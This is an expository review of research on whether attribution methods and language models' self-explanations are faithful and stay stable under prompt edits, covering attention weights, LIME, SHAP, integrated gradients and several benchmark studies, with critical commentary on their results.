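A transformer calculates attention weights whenever it processes text, so they cost almost nothing to collect. At each position *i*, the network compares a query vector *q*ᵢ with a key vector *k*ⱼ for every position *j* that it can draw on:

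*a*ᵢⱼ = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights sum to one and determine how much of each position's content enters the mixture at position *i*. A model has many sets of these weights in every layer, and analysts have to combine them somehow. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) sums them over all layers. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention rollout, which follows the weights from layer to layer and also allows for the connections that bypass attention.

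Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that the value of attention as an explanation depends on how one defines and tests explanation.

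Jain and Wallace's second finding, that other attention weights could have led to the same label, does not show that the actual weights played no part in it. But there are simpler reasons to be cautious about using the weights as scores for the answer. Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight on "bad" doesn't indicate whether the word counted for or against "positive". The weights also don't show what the network did with the mixture afterwards. They accurately describe one step of the internal computation, and using them as scores for the answer requires further evidence.

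### Who can run each method

| Method | What it needs | Work for one label |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One call per word, plus one |
| LIME | Outputs only | Often hundreds of calls |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Often hundreds of calls |
| Integrated gradients | The weights, to compute gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Attention | Values inside the network | One run |

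A customer of a closed commercial model therefore cannot use the last two methods. The others work best with probabilities. According to the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude do not supply them, while GPT-4 and Gemini supply them only for the most likely tokens. Analysts can use the label alone, but the scores become coarse. In our example, deleting either "not" or "bad" changes the label from "positive" to "negative", so the two words would get the same occlusion score. Repeating each call many times at a non-zero temperature would estimate the probabilities, but at many times the cost.

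### From one label to a long answer

These methods all explain a single number, and a paragraph of generated text supplies many, one probability for each token *y*ₜ. The log-probability of the whole answer *y* to the prompt *x* is the sum

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

An analyst can attribute one term of this sum, the total, or the difference between two possible tokens, such as "positive" and "negative". The analyst also chooses which tokens can receive a score. Nguyen uses a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so they get high scores if they are scored at all. An analyst who wants to know which English word produced "noir" should hold the French words fixed and score only the prompt, which identifies "black".

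The choice makes a large difference. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on 120 questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The words the model had already generated received 29% of the total score, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen excluded the generated words, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Even replacing a token's probability with its logarithm reordered the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

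Nguyen warns that the source document may have contributed to an invented fact in a summary even when the scores fall mostly on the summary's words just before that fact. The scores measure only what helped to predict the next token, and the document may have shaped those earlier words too.

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt token one score by calculating scores at several steps of the answer, discarding those of the generated words and averaging the rest. A variant for closed models masks one prompt token at a time, has the model write a new answer, and measures how much the meaning changes. This variant did best in the paper's tests on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. However, a change in meaning is different from a change in the probability of the original wording. If masking a word makes the model write "favourable" instead of "positive", the meaning hardly changes,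 but the probability of the original wording may fall sharply.

The analyst must also choose the size of the units. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a full table for a prompt of eight tokens and an answer of six has 48 scores. Larger units are easier to read and take less computation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores whole sections of companies' risk disclosures. The disclosures have five sections on average, and exact Shapley values for five sections take only 2⁵ = 32 evaluations. In our example review, treating "not bad" as one unit gives it a score of 0.2 under both occlusion and Shapley values. This removes the disagreement between the two methods, but also any information about how the two words work together.

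The score also depends on what replaces a removed word. Deleting "bad" from "The film was not bad" leaves "The film was not", and the model may be reacting to the broken sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* compares methods that insert an end-of-text marker with one called ReAGent, which inserts words predicted by another language model. Natural substitutes avoid broken text, but the score then measures the original word's effect relative to the substitute, such as "bad" compared with "good".

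Shilpika and colleagues avoid picking a substitute by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. Their score for the prompt token at position *i* is

*A*ᵢ = log [ P(*r* | *p*) / Σ P(*r* | *p*′) P(*p*′ᵢ | the rest of the prompt) ]

where *r* is the response, *p* is the prompt, and *p*′ is the prompt with another token in position *i*. More likely substitutes count for more. The method has no settings to adjust, but the cost grows with the size of the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens.

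Even ordinary methods need many model calls to cover a whole dataset. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected models' answers. The main experiment sampled 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of adjectives for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model. Across all five models, the main and follow-up experiments took about 1.4 million calls. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that researchers designed such methods for tables and images and have not adapted them well to language models.

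### Do the methods agree in practice?

Different attribution methods sometimes agree. *CALM* (2026) averaged the SHAP and LIME scores of words over a test set about stereotypes, and words such as "terrorist" and "sexist" scored high with both. But averages over many texts can hide disagreement on individual texts, and almost any method should score such loaded words highly. *DMDIntel* (2026) compared methods on individual sentences with two small models. SHAP recovered several words in a reference list, and integrated gradients did worst.

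Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made a much larger comparison while studying whether a model's answer and its post hoc rationale depend on the same parts of the question. They built a benchmark of more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 rationales from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets on common sense and school science. For each question, they did the following:

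1. They recorded the model's answer and scored each token of the question by its effect on the answer's log-probability.
2. They asked the model why it had chosen the answer and sampled five rationales.
3. They scored the tokens of the question again, this time by their effect on the log-probability of each rationale.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores for the answer and the scores for each rationale.

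They did this with LIME (500 altered texts each time) and a version of integrated gradients (25 steps). CC-SHAP, an earlier test of the same kind based on Shapley values, takes more than four minutes per example.

The correlation shows which words a rationale depends on, but not whether the rationale is true. If the model labelled our review "positive" because of "not", the false rationale "I paid no attention to the word 'not'" could still get a high correlation, since the model would be unlikely to write it if the review didn't contain "not".

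Using LIME on ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions, Admoni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18 between the larger model's rationales and its answers. The best of the five rationales averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. With integrated gradients, the overall average was 0.42, so the rationales look more than twice as consistent under that method. If integrated gradients gives early tokens higher scores whatever the output, that alone might raise the correlation. Rationales were no more consistent with correct answers than with wrong ones.

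Admoni and colleagues then checked whether LIME and integrated gradients ranked the five rationales in the same order. Over 10,880 ECQA questions, the two methods chose the same top rationale only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree about as much on average, so the paper's description of this as "moderate agreement" is too generous. The comparison covers only rankings of rationales, however, so the two methods might agree better about individual words.

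Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write more consistent rationales. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair contained the rationale with the highest correlation of the five, which was preferred, and the one with the lowest. With LIME as the guide, the larger model's average correlation on ECQA rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best rationales alone lowered it to 0.11. Accuracy on the dataset used for training changed by no more than 1.5%. The gains in correlation carried over to other datasets, but accuracy there sometimes fell further, in one case from 81.3% to 77.7%.

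These gains are modest, and some of the percentages in the paper make them look larger. A reported improvement of 92.6% on one dataset is a rise in the worst-case correlation from −0.019 to 0.018. In a check on a Qwen model, the best and worst scores rose by less than 0.001 and the median fell. Part of the improvement seems to come from changes in how the model answers. When the trained 3-billion-parameter model wrote rationales for the original model's answers on ECQA, the average LIME correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.225 before training. It reached 0.247 only when the trained model also gave the answers.

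Training guided by one attribution method hardly improved the correlations measured with another. On ECQA, training guided by integrated gradients raised the smaller model's average correlation from 0.37 to 0.42 when measured with integrated gradients, but the correlation measured with LIME went from 0.194 to 0.192. Admoni and colleagues report eight such comparisons, covering both models and two datasets. Four of the LIME scores rose and four fell, none by more than 0.005, which is about the size of the reported margins of error. They also found that training guided by LIME had similarly little effect on the correlations measured with integrated gradients.

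They conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. The formulas make that likely, and our two-word example shows how far apart the notions can be. But the rankings would also agree only at chance level if either one were mostly noise. The gains on new questions are evidence against pure noise, because a model could not learn to improve a random score, but it could still have learned a quirk of the method. Admoni and colleagues reject this because training also improved cosine similarity, a measure of agreement that was not used to choose the pairs. Yet they calculated both measures from the same attribution scores, so a quirk in those scores could raise both. A developer who reports that a model's rationales match its decisions should therefore name the attribution method, since another method might have ranked different rationales higher.

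## Experiments that reword the prompt and compare explanations

In a stability experiment, the experimenter edits the prompt, applies the same explanation method to both versions, and calculates how closely the two explanations agree. Admoni and colleagues instead compared different attribution methods on the same questions.

### Measuring agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. To calculate it, take every possible pair of features and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*). With *n* features,

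τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2]

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Suppose one explanation of the film review ranks four words in the order "not", "bad", "film", "was", and another ranks them "bad", "not", "film", "was". Five of the six word pairs keep their order and one doesn't, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Swapping "film" and "was" instead would also give 0.67, although few readers would care which of those two came third. The Spearman correlation for the same swap is 0.8, so τ and Spearman values are not directly comparable.

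If no two features have the same score, the share of feature pairs that the two explanations rank in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.6 therefore means that one pair in five is ranked in opposite orders.

The Jaccard index compares two sets, such as the important words in each explanation, by dividing the number of members they share by the number that appear in either. If the important words are "not" and "bad" in one explanation and "not" and "film" in the other, the sets share one word out of three, and the index is 0.33. Half the words in each set also appear in the other, so a Jaccard index can understate the overlap.

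Cosine similarity can compare two texts. The experimenter turns each text into a list of word counts, *v* and *w*, and calculates

cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖)

Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Word order doesn't affect the score, so the rationales '"not" reverses "bad"' and '"bad" reverses "not"' score 1, although only the first makes sense. Two rationales that make the same point in different words may score close to 0. The same formula can compare two lists of attribution scores.

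### Two controls

These numbers are hard to interpret without a repeat run on the unchanged prompt. Suppose a model's rankings before and after a rewording have a tau of 0.6. If two runs on the original prompt also have a tau of 0.6, the rewording may have had no effect. If those two runs instead have a tau of 0.95, most of the disagreement comes from the rewording.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this background noise but may not remove it, because the way the software groups requests can introduce small numerical differences. When building their dataset in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) used settings that make a model's output independent of this grouping. They also discarded any trial in which a fresh run of the original conversation did not exactly reproduce the stored one. Experiments on explanations would benefit from the same precautions.

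The other control is whether the answer changes. If a model labels the review positive after one prompt and negative after another, the two explanations ought to differ, because they explain different answers. Experimenters should report separately the cases where the answer stays the same.

### Changing the prompting strategy

Teofili and colleagues tried the three strategies described earlier (zero-shot, step-by-step and ten worked examples) on ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They set the temperature to zero and used ten datasets with about 9,600 test pairs of records. Seven datasets were existing benchmarks of products, beers and restaurants. The other three were new, so the models could not have seen them in training, and one of these was a stress test with 105 fields per record.

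For each pair of records, the researchers ranked the fields by the scores the model had written and calculated tau between the rankings from different strategies. The averages over the ten datasets were:

| Model | Zero-shot and step-by-step | Zero-shot and examples | Step-by-step and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

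Ignoring ties, ChatGPT-5's rankings disagreed on just under one in five pairs of fields, and Claude's on about one in three. Agreement varied widely around the averages. On the dataset of watches, tau between Claude's zero-shot ranking and its ranking after examples was only 0.09, while on the fictional books, tau between Llama's rankings under the other two strategies reached 0.83. All three models were inconsistent on the records with 105 fields, where no tau exceeded 0.24.

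The counterfactuals also varied across strategies. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, and ChatGPT-5 was again the most stable. These figures may overstate how similar the counterfactuals were. Each one is a copy of the two records with a few values changed, so two counterfactuals could share most of their words but none of their edits.

Asking for scores at a different level of detail had a larger effect. Teofili and colleagues asked for scores for whole fields and, separately, for single words, then averaged the word scores within each field and compared the rankings. Tau was often close to zero and never exceeded 0.38 on any dataset. Averaging explains some of the disagreement. If a product title contains one decisive model number and six irrelevant words, the title should get a high score as a field but gets a low average. Even so, users could get almost unrelated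 accounts of what mattered depending on whether they asked for word scores or field scores.

The experiment lacks both controls. Teofili and colleagues don't report tau between two runs of the same prompt, or how often the three strategies produced the same answer. They repeated everything five times and found that their metrics varied by less than 5%, but an average can stay steady while the individual rankings behind it change.

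All three models matched the restaurant dataset's 189 test pairs without error, so their answers presumably did not change from one strategy to another, though the paper gives only one accuracy figure per model, not one per strategy. Claude's tau values on this dataset were still low, at 0.32, 0.47 and 0.49. The first is slightly below its average for that pair of strategies, and the other two are above theirs. Changed answers therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the instability of Claude's explanations.

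These results concern the largest prompt edits, so the tau values are not evidence that a synonym or an extra space would greatly change an explanation.

### Self-explanations against perturbation methods

Teofili and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with three methods that work by altering the records and querying the model again:

- LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records.
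- CERTA finds another record that would get the opposite answer and copies its values across until the model changes its mind. A field scores highly if the answer often changes only when that field does.
- MINUN produces counterfactuals. It looks for a short series of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one record towards the other and reverses the answer.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. After each deletion they measured the model's F1, an accuracy score that balances missed matches against false ones. They then calculated the area under the curve of F1 against the share deleted. A small area means that F1 collapsed early, as it should if the top-ranked features were the ones the model needed. The area averaged 0.13 to 0.32 for the models' own scores, depending on the model, the strategy and the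 unit, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for LEMON and 0.03 to 0.04 for CERTA.

Counterfactuals showed a similar gap. The models' own counterfactuals reversed the answer in 62% to 83% of cases on average, MINUN's in 81% to 91%, and CERTA's every time.

The perturbation methods have an advantage in these tests because they find explanations the same way the tests grade them, by altering the records and checking whether the answer changes. CERTA's perfect score is nearly automatic, since it keeps changing values until the answer flips. The results are still evidence against the self-explanations, because a statement that a certain edit would change the answer is a checkable prediction, and these predictions failed at a high rate, 17% to 38%.

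Some of the published numbers also look wrong. The success rates of field-level counterfactuals are identical for ChatGPT-5 and Llama across all ten datasets and all three strategies. Llama's results for the perturbation methods on the deletion test are the same for fields as for single words. These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, so comparisons between the models deserve caution. The overall gap between self-explanations and perturbation methods is large and also appears in results without this problem, such as Claude's.

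The deletion test shows why stability and faithfulness need to be measured separately. Claude's rankings were the least stable of the three but did about as well as ChatGPT-5's on deletion. With field scores, Claude averaged 0.21, 0.23 and 0.18 across the strategies, and ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.23, 0.24 and 0.15. These averages give ChatGPT-5 no consistent lead, although Teofili and colleagues call its scores consistently the most trustworthy. Claude's rankings changed a great deal with the strategy while their test results changed little, so either several rankings were about equally good or the test was too coarse to separate them.

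The study also reports that Claude's scores were much more faithful when its answer was right than when it was wrong, with a gap of about 0.47 under two of the strategies. This finding is doubtful. The test treats a loss of accuracy as the sign of a faithful explanation, but accuracy can't fall when the answer is already wrong. Deleting the words that caused a mistake might even correct it. If the researchers scored wrong answers the same way as right ones, a faithful explanation of a mistake could score poorly.

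The perturbation methods' main drawback is the cost of the extra calls to the model. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid called Ellmer:

1. Ask the model to explain its answer with each of the three strategies.
2. Take the highest-scoring features from each reply and keep those that appear most often. The shortlist contains half of the fields, or five words.
3. If the shortlist has too small a share of the total score, lengthen it.
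4. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN on the shortlist only.

On the deletion test, Ellmer with CERTA averaged 0.03 to 0.06, close to CERTA alone. According to the body of the paper, it uses a tenth to a hundredth of the tokens that a full perturbation method uses, although the abstract gives a saving of only up to a factor of ten. Ellmer uses the instability by treating agreement between prompts as a sign that a feature deserves a closer look. The shortlists evidently contained most of the features that mattered, but that is a modest achievement when a shortlist includes half of the fields, and Ellmer still relies on the perturbation method for the measurement itself.

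### Counterfactuals under three kinds of request

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* has a cleaner design in one respect, because the model answers before the prompts diverge. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, labelled film reviews and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text so that its own label would change, under one of three conditions. The first was a plain request that named the opposite label, the second kept the original exchange in the context, and the third asked the model to identify its reasons before editing. The model then labelled the edited text.

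Keeping the original exchange in the context gave the highest share of changed labels in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Asking for reasons first made the edits smaller and more human-looking but less likely to change the label. Larger models tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success rate, and each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in that rate. By contrast, Madsen and colleagues report that their findings on faithfulness held across prompt variations.

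The study compares averages rather than individual explanations, so it cannot show how stable the explanations were. Two conditions could have the same success rate and still produce different explanations for every review. Suppose the plain request turns our review into "The film was bad" and the version with the original exchange turns it into "The film was not good". Both edits would probably reverse the label and count as successes, but the first suggests that the answer depended on "not", and the second that it depended on "bad".

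### Paraphrasing the text

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* measures how SHAP values change when each word in the input has a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which have 66 million to 125 million parameters. They are classifiers that return a label and don't write replies, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

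BERT's stability score on a test set of sentences from film reviews fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after the swaps, a drop of about 14%. With 200 samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The other models' scores also fell.

However, the score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different sentences with the same label, not between those of a sentence and its own paraphrase. For example, "The film was not bad" might be paired with a rave about a war film, first in their original wording and then with synonyms in both. A fall in the average shows that some explanations changed, but not how many or by how much. Every explanation could also change while the average stayed the same.

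The low starting similarity is another reason for caution. A sentence's SHAP values form a list with one number per token, and the formula apparently compares the third token of one sentence with the third token of another, even if the words are unrelated. If so, a similarity near 0.1 is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. Random synonyms also don't always preserve meaning. WordNet lists "spoiled" as a synonym of "bad" because both can describe food, so a swap could turn "The film was not bad" into "The film was not spoiled".

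Subramanian and colleagues tested paraphrases of whole messages. They trained a model called MTAG-Probe to identify which user turns, and which passages within them, led a chatbot to give an unsafe reply. The test set had 364 conversations, half of them harmless. After the researchers paraphrased every user turn, the F1 for identifying the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9, a drop of 15.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 21.5). The Spearman correlation between the turns' scores before and after paraphrasing was 0.42. The F1 for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

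The small drop for passages is less reassuring than it looks, because a high score is easy to get on part of the test data. In one subset, 82% of the characters that counted towards the score belonged to genuine evidence. A program that marked every character in that subset would get an F1 of about 90. The test for turns is harder, so its result is more informative.

The large drop for turns may mean that MTAG-Probe became worse at finding the evidence, or that the evidence moved. The researchers kept the original labels, many of which they had established by replacing a turn with neutral text and checking whether the chatbot still gave an unsafe reply. They did not repeat this test with the paraphrased turns. They also reused the chatbot's original replies, which is the only reason the answer stayed the same. Most importantly, the scores come from MTAG-Probe, a separate model with 397 million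 parameters, and not from the chatbot. The experiment shows that a detector can be sensitive to wording, which matters to anyone who uses one to audit conversations, but it does not show whether the chatbot's own explanation would have changed.

### Adding one token

In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) tested their attribution method, gSMILE, which works like LIME but measures how much the meaning of the model's written reply changes. They scored the words of ten prompts, added one irrelevant token to the end of each prompt, scored the words again, and compared the two sets of important words.

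The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.62 means they share about 77% of their words, and an index of 0.44 or 0.45 means they share a little over 60%. Adding one token therefore replaced roughly two in five of the important words for Llama and Claude. These figures hardly support the paper's conclusion that gSMILE gives stable attributions.

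Some of the turnover could be noise, because gSMILE relies on a sample of altered prompts and the models may also word their replies differently from run to run. Dehghani and colleagues ran each model ten times on a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?". The standard deviation of the word scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. GPT-3.5 had both the most repeatable scores and the most stable sets of words, which suggests that noise accounts for part of the difference between the models. How large a part cannot be determined from these runs, because they cover only one prompt and measure the spread of the scores instead of the overlap between sets.

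It is also unclear whether the replies changed. A question about the meaning of life has no label to hold constant, and a model could write about religion in one reply and family in the next. The important words in the prompt might then differ because the replies did.

### Changing the facts

Some experiments described as tests of robustness change the information in the prompt instead of its wording. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to explain why a shop had recommended an item to a customer. The prompt included the customer's synthetic history of 10 to 50 interactions. The researchers added random items, shuffled the order, mixed in purchases from other categories, replaced some of the history or deleted details. They applied each of these five changes at five levels of severity to 20 customers' histories, which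 gave 500 comparisons per model.

The agreement score is a weighted average of four measures: the cosine similarity of word counts, the Jaccard index for keywords, the overlap in short sequences of words, and the similarity in length. The overall average was 0.509. The largest model scored 0.532 and the two smallest 0.492 each.

A low score here is not necessarily a fault. If an experiment replaces half the novels in a customer's history with trainers, the reason for recommending a book has changed, and a faithful explanation should change too.

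Agreement was only 1.7% lower after the most severe changes than after the mildest, even though the mildest version of one change added a single random item and the most severe version of another replaced up to half of the history. If a tiny change lowers agreement nearly as much as a drastic one, the changes probably don't cause much of the disagreement. The models may simply choose different words each time they write an explanation. Repeat runs on unaltered histories would show whether they do, and the average of 0.509 is hard to interpret without them.

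### Edits that an adversary searches for

Research on unstable explanations for text began with deliberate attacks on small classifiers. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues presented ExplainFooler, a program that swaps words to change the scores from LIME or integrated gradients as much as possible while keeping the classifier's label the same. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average reduced the correlation between the old and new word rankings by more than 20%. In 2022, Ivankay and colleagues introduced TextExplanationFooler, which extended the attack to a wider range of classifiers and attribution methods. Its edits often worked on models and methods it had not targeted.

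These attacks control for the answer better than most later experiments, since the search rejects any edit that changes the label. But they don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes the explanation. Suppose one synonym swap in 200 would scramble the scores for a given review. A program that tries every swap will find it, while a person who rewords the review once will almost certainly miss it.

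The worst case matters when the person writing the prompt wants to hide something. For example, a lender that wanted to conceal its model's reliance on postcodes could try many wordings and keep the one whose explanation featured income. For a customer who types a question once, the average case matters instead.

### The results by size of edit

| Edit | Study | What the researchers compared | Did the answer stay the same? |
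|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Dehghani and colleagues | Attribution scores | Not reported |
| Paraphrase | *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability* | SHAP values of different sentences | Paired sentences share a label |
| Paraphrase | Subramanian and colleagues | Evidence scores from a separate model | Yes, because the old replies stayed in place |
| Prompting strategy | Teofili and colleagues | Self-explanations | Not reported |
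| Prompting strategy | *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Average success of counterfactuals | Yes, because the answer came first |
| Changed facts | Zhang and colleagues | Written explanations | Yes, the recommended item was fixed |
| Adversarial swaps | ExplainFooler, TextExplanationFooler | Attribution scores | Yes, by design |

Changing the prompting strategy, the largest edit, substantially changes the scores that models write for their own answers. This is the firmest result, and for Claude it held even on a dataset where the answers almost certainly stayed the same.

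Evidence on trivial edits is limited. Dehghani and colleagues' experiment used ten prompts, a noisy attribution method and models that their developers replaced long ago.

There is little evidence on current models for edits of any size. The newest models whose explanations these researchers compared are ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The results on paraphrases come from small classifiers and a purpose-built detector. None of the researchers asked a chatbot to explain an answer, reworded the request without changing its meaning, and compared the two explanations, using a repeat run as the baseline. Users make this kind of change when they type "why did you say that?" instead of "explain your answer".

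## Where the variation comes from

Suppose someone asks about the film review with "why did you say that?" and the model cites the word "not". In a new session the same person submits the same review, types "explain your answer", and the model cites the mild tone. Any of the following may have contributed to the difference:

- The model: a change to the prompt changes the activations, so the model may have reached its answer in another way, or reached another answer.
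- The explaining procedure: models sample the tokens of a written explanation, and many attribution methods delete random sets of words. Either can give two results for the same answer.
- The request: the words that ask for an explanation are part of the prompt, so asking changes what the network processes.

To find out how much each one matters, an experimenter has to vary it while holding the other two fixed.

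### How often an edit changes the answer

The simplest way to study the model's part in the variation is to edit the question and check the answer, without asking for an explanation. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) did this with eight models and six multiple-choice tests. They added typos or stray spaces, put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question, added context such as a persona, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level edits and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer.

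Putting quotation marks around the question caused the largest average loss from one kind of edit, 27.3 percentage points, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with worked examples in the prompt. Without worked examples, the largest loss was 21.6 points, when the same edit lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points from the quotation marks. Typos lowered its score by about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and by 4.3 points on average over the six tests. Paraphrases lowered most models' scores little or not at all, but GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost up to 5.7 points.

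By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the edits were usually much larger than a user mistyping a single word of a film review.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas, hashes and question marks. The gap in MMLU score between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more robust than the 8B model. Naming the character in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, which suggests that the model had been misreading the layout.

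GPT-4o had the widest gap, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a difference of 45.6 points. But its average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Someone who picked a separator without searching for a bad one would usually lose far fewer than 45.6 points.

### Scoring, averages and single answers

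Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. If a model labels a review "favourable" and the listed answer is "positive", the scoring software marks the model wrong, although the two labels mean the same thing. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format.

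On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when software compared the likelihoods of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points. When another language model read Gemma's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the second method. That is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates, so they presumably meant 1.7.)

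*Brittlebench* and *Flaw or Artifact?* can both be right. Rigid scoring probably inflates some of the losses in *Brittlebench*, where the software read only answers placed inside a special tag. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, about half what random guessing would achieve, so many of the replies probably contained no answer that the software could read. The two teams also made different edits. Hua and colleagues used fluent rewordings, which did little harm to most models in *Brittlebench* too.

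Average accuracy can also stay stable when the correctness of individual answers changes. Hua and colleagues had people judge the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, with a range from 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Correctness changed at least once on the other 27%, but average accuracy barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues nonetheless take the 73% figure as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

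Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, similarly found that, on average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a wording that hurts one example may help another.

These figures may understate how often answers change, because switching from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the score. Someone who wants an explanation is asking about one answer, and they can't tell from a steady average score whether that answer is stable.

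### The same answer from a different computation

A prompt edit changes a model's activations even when the answer stays the same. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) gave open models with up to 4 billion parameters the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared the activations. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between the activations for two templates grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Activations also tend to be larger in later layers, which may explain part of the growth.

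Liu and Chu connect this distance to the output with an approximation that holds for small differences:

|Δ log P(*y*)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(*y*)‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

Here Δ*h* is the difference between the activations for the two prompts, *y* is a token, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the activations. When the right-hand side is large, the output can change a lot but doesn't have to. Liu and Chu therefore also forced Δ*h* to zero at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to the template. Some reduction was inevitable, since identical activations lead to identical outputs, but the experiment still confirms that the differences affect the answer.

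Would an explanation change too? Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for cases where the explanation changed and the output didn't. They explain an output by splitting it into interactions. An interaction is the effect of a set of words appearing together, over and above the effects of the smaller sets within it. For a set *S*,

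*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*)

where the sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, and *v*(*T*) is the model's output when only the words in *T* are present. For "not" and "bad" in the film review, this gives 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5, the same 0.8 that occlusion and Shapley values credited differently. (Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer instead of its probability.) The interactions add up to the output for the full text, apart from a constant for the empty text. Two quite different sets of interactions can therefore have the same total.

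Qin and colleagues made small changes only to the template around a question and its answer options, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". They called an interaction unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's output stayed the same.

An edit can change an explanation without changing the answer, because attribution scores depend on the model's output for texts that the user never submitted. In the film review example, suppose a change of template leaves the probability of "positive" for the full review at 0.7, but raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 for the cut version "The film was not". The occlusion score of "bad" then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so the user sees the same label and confidence but a different explanation.

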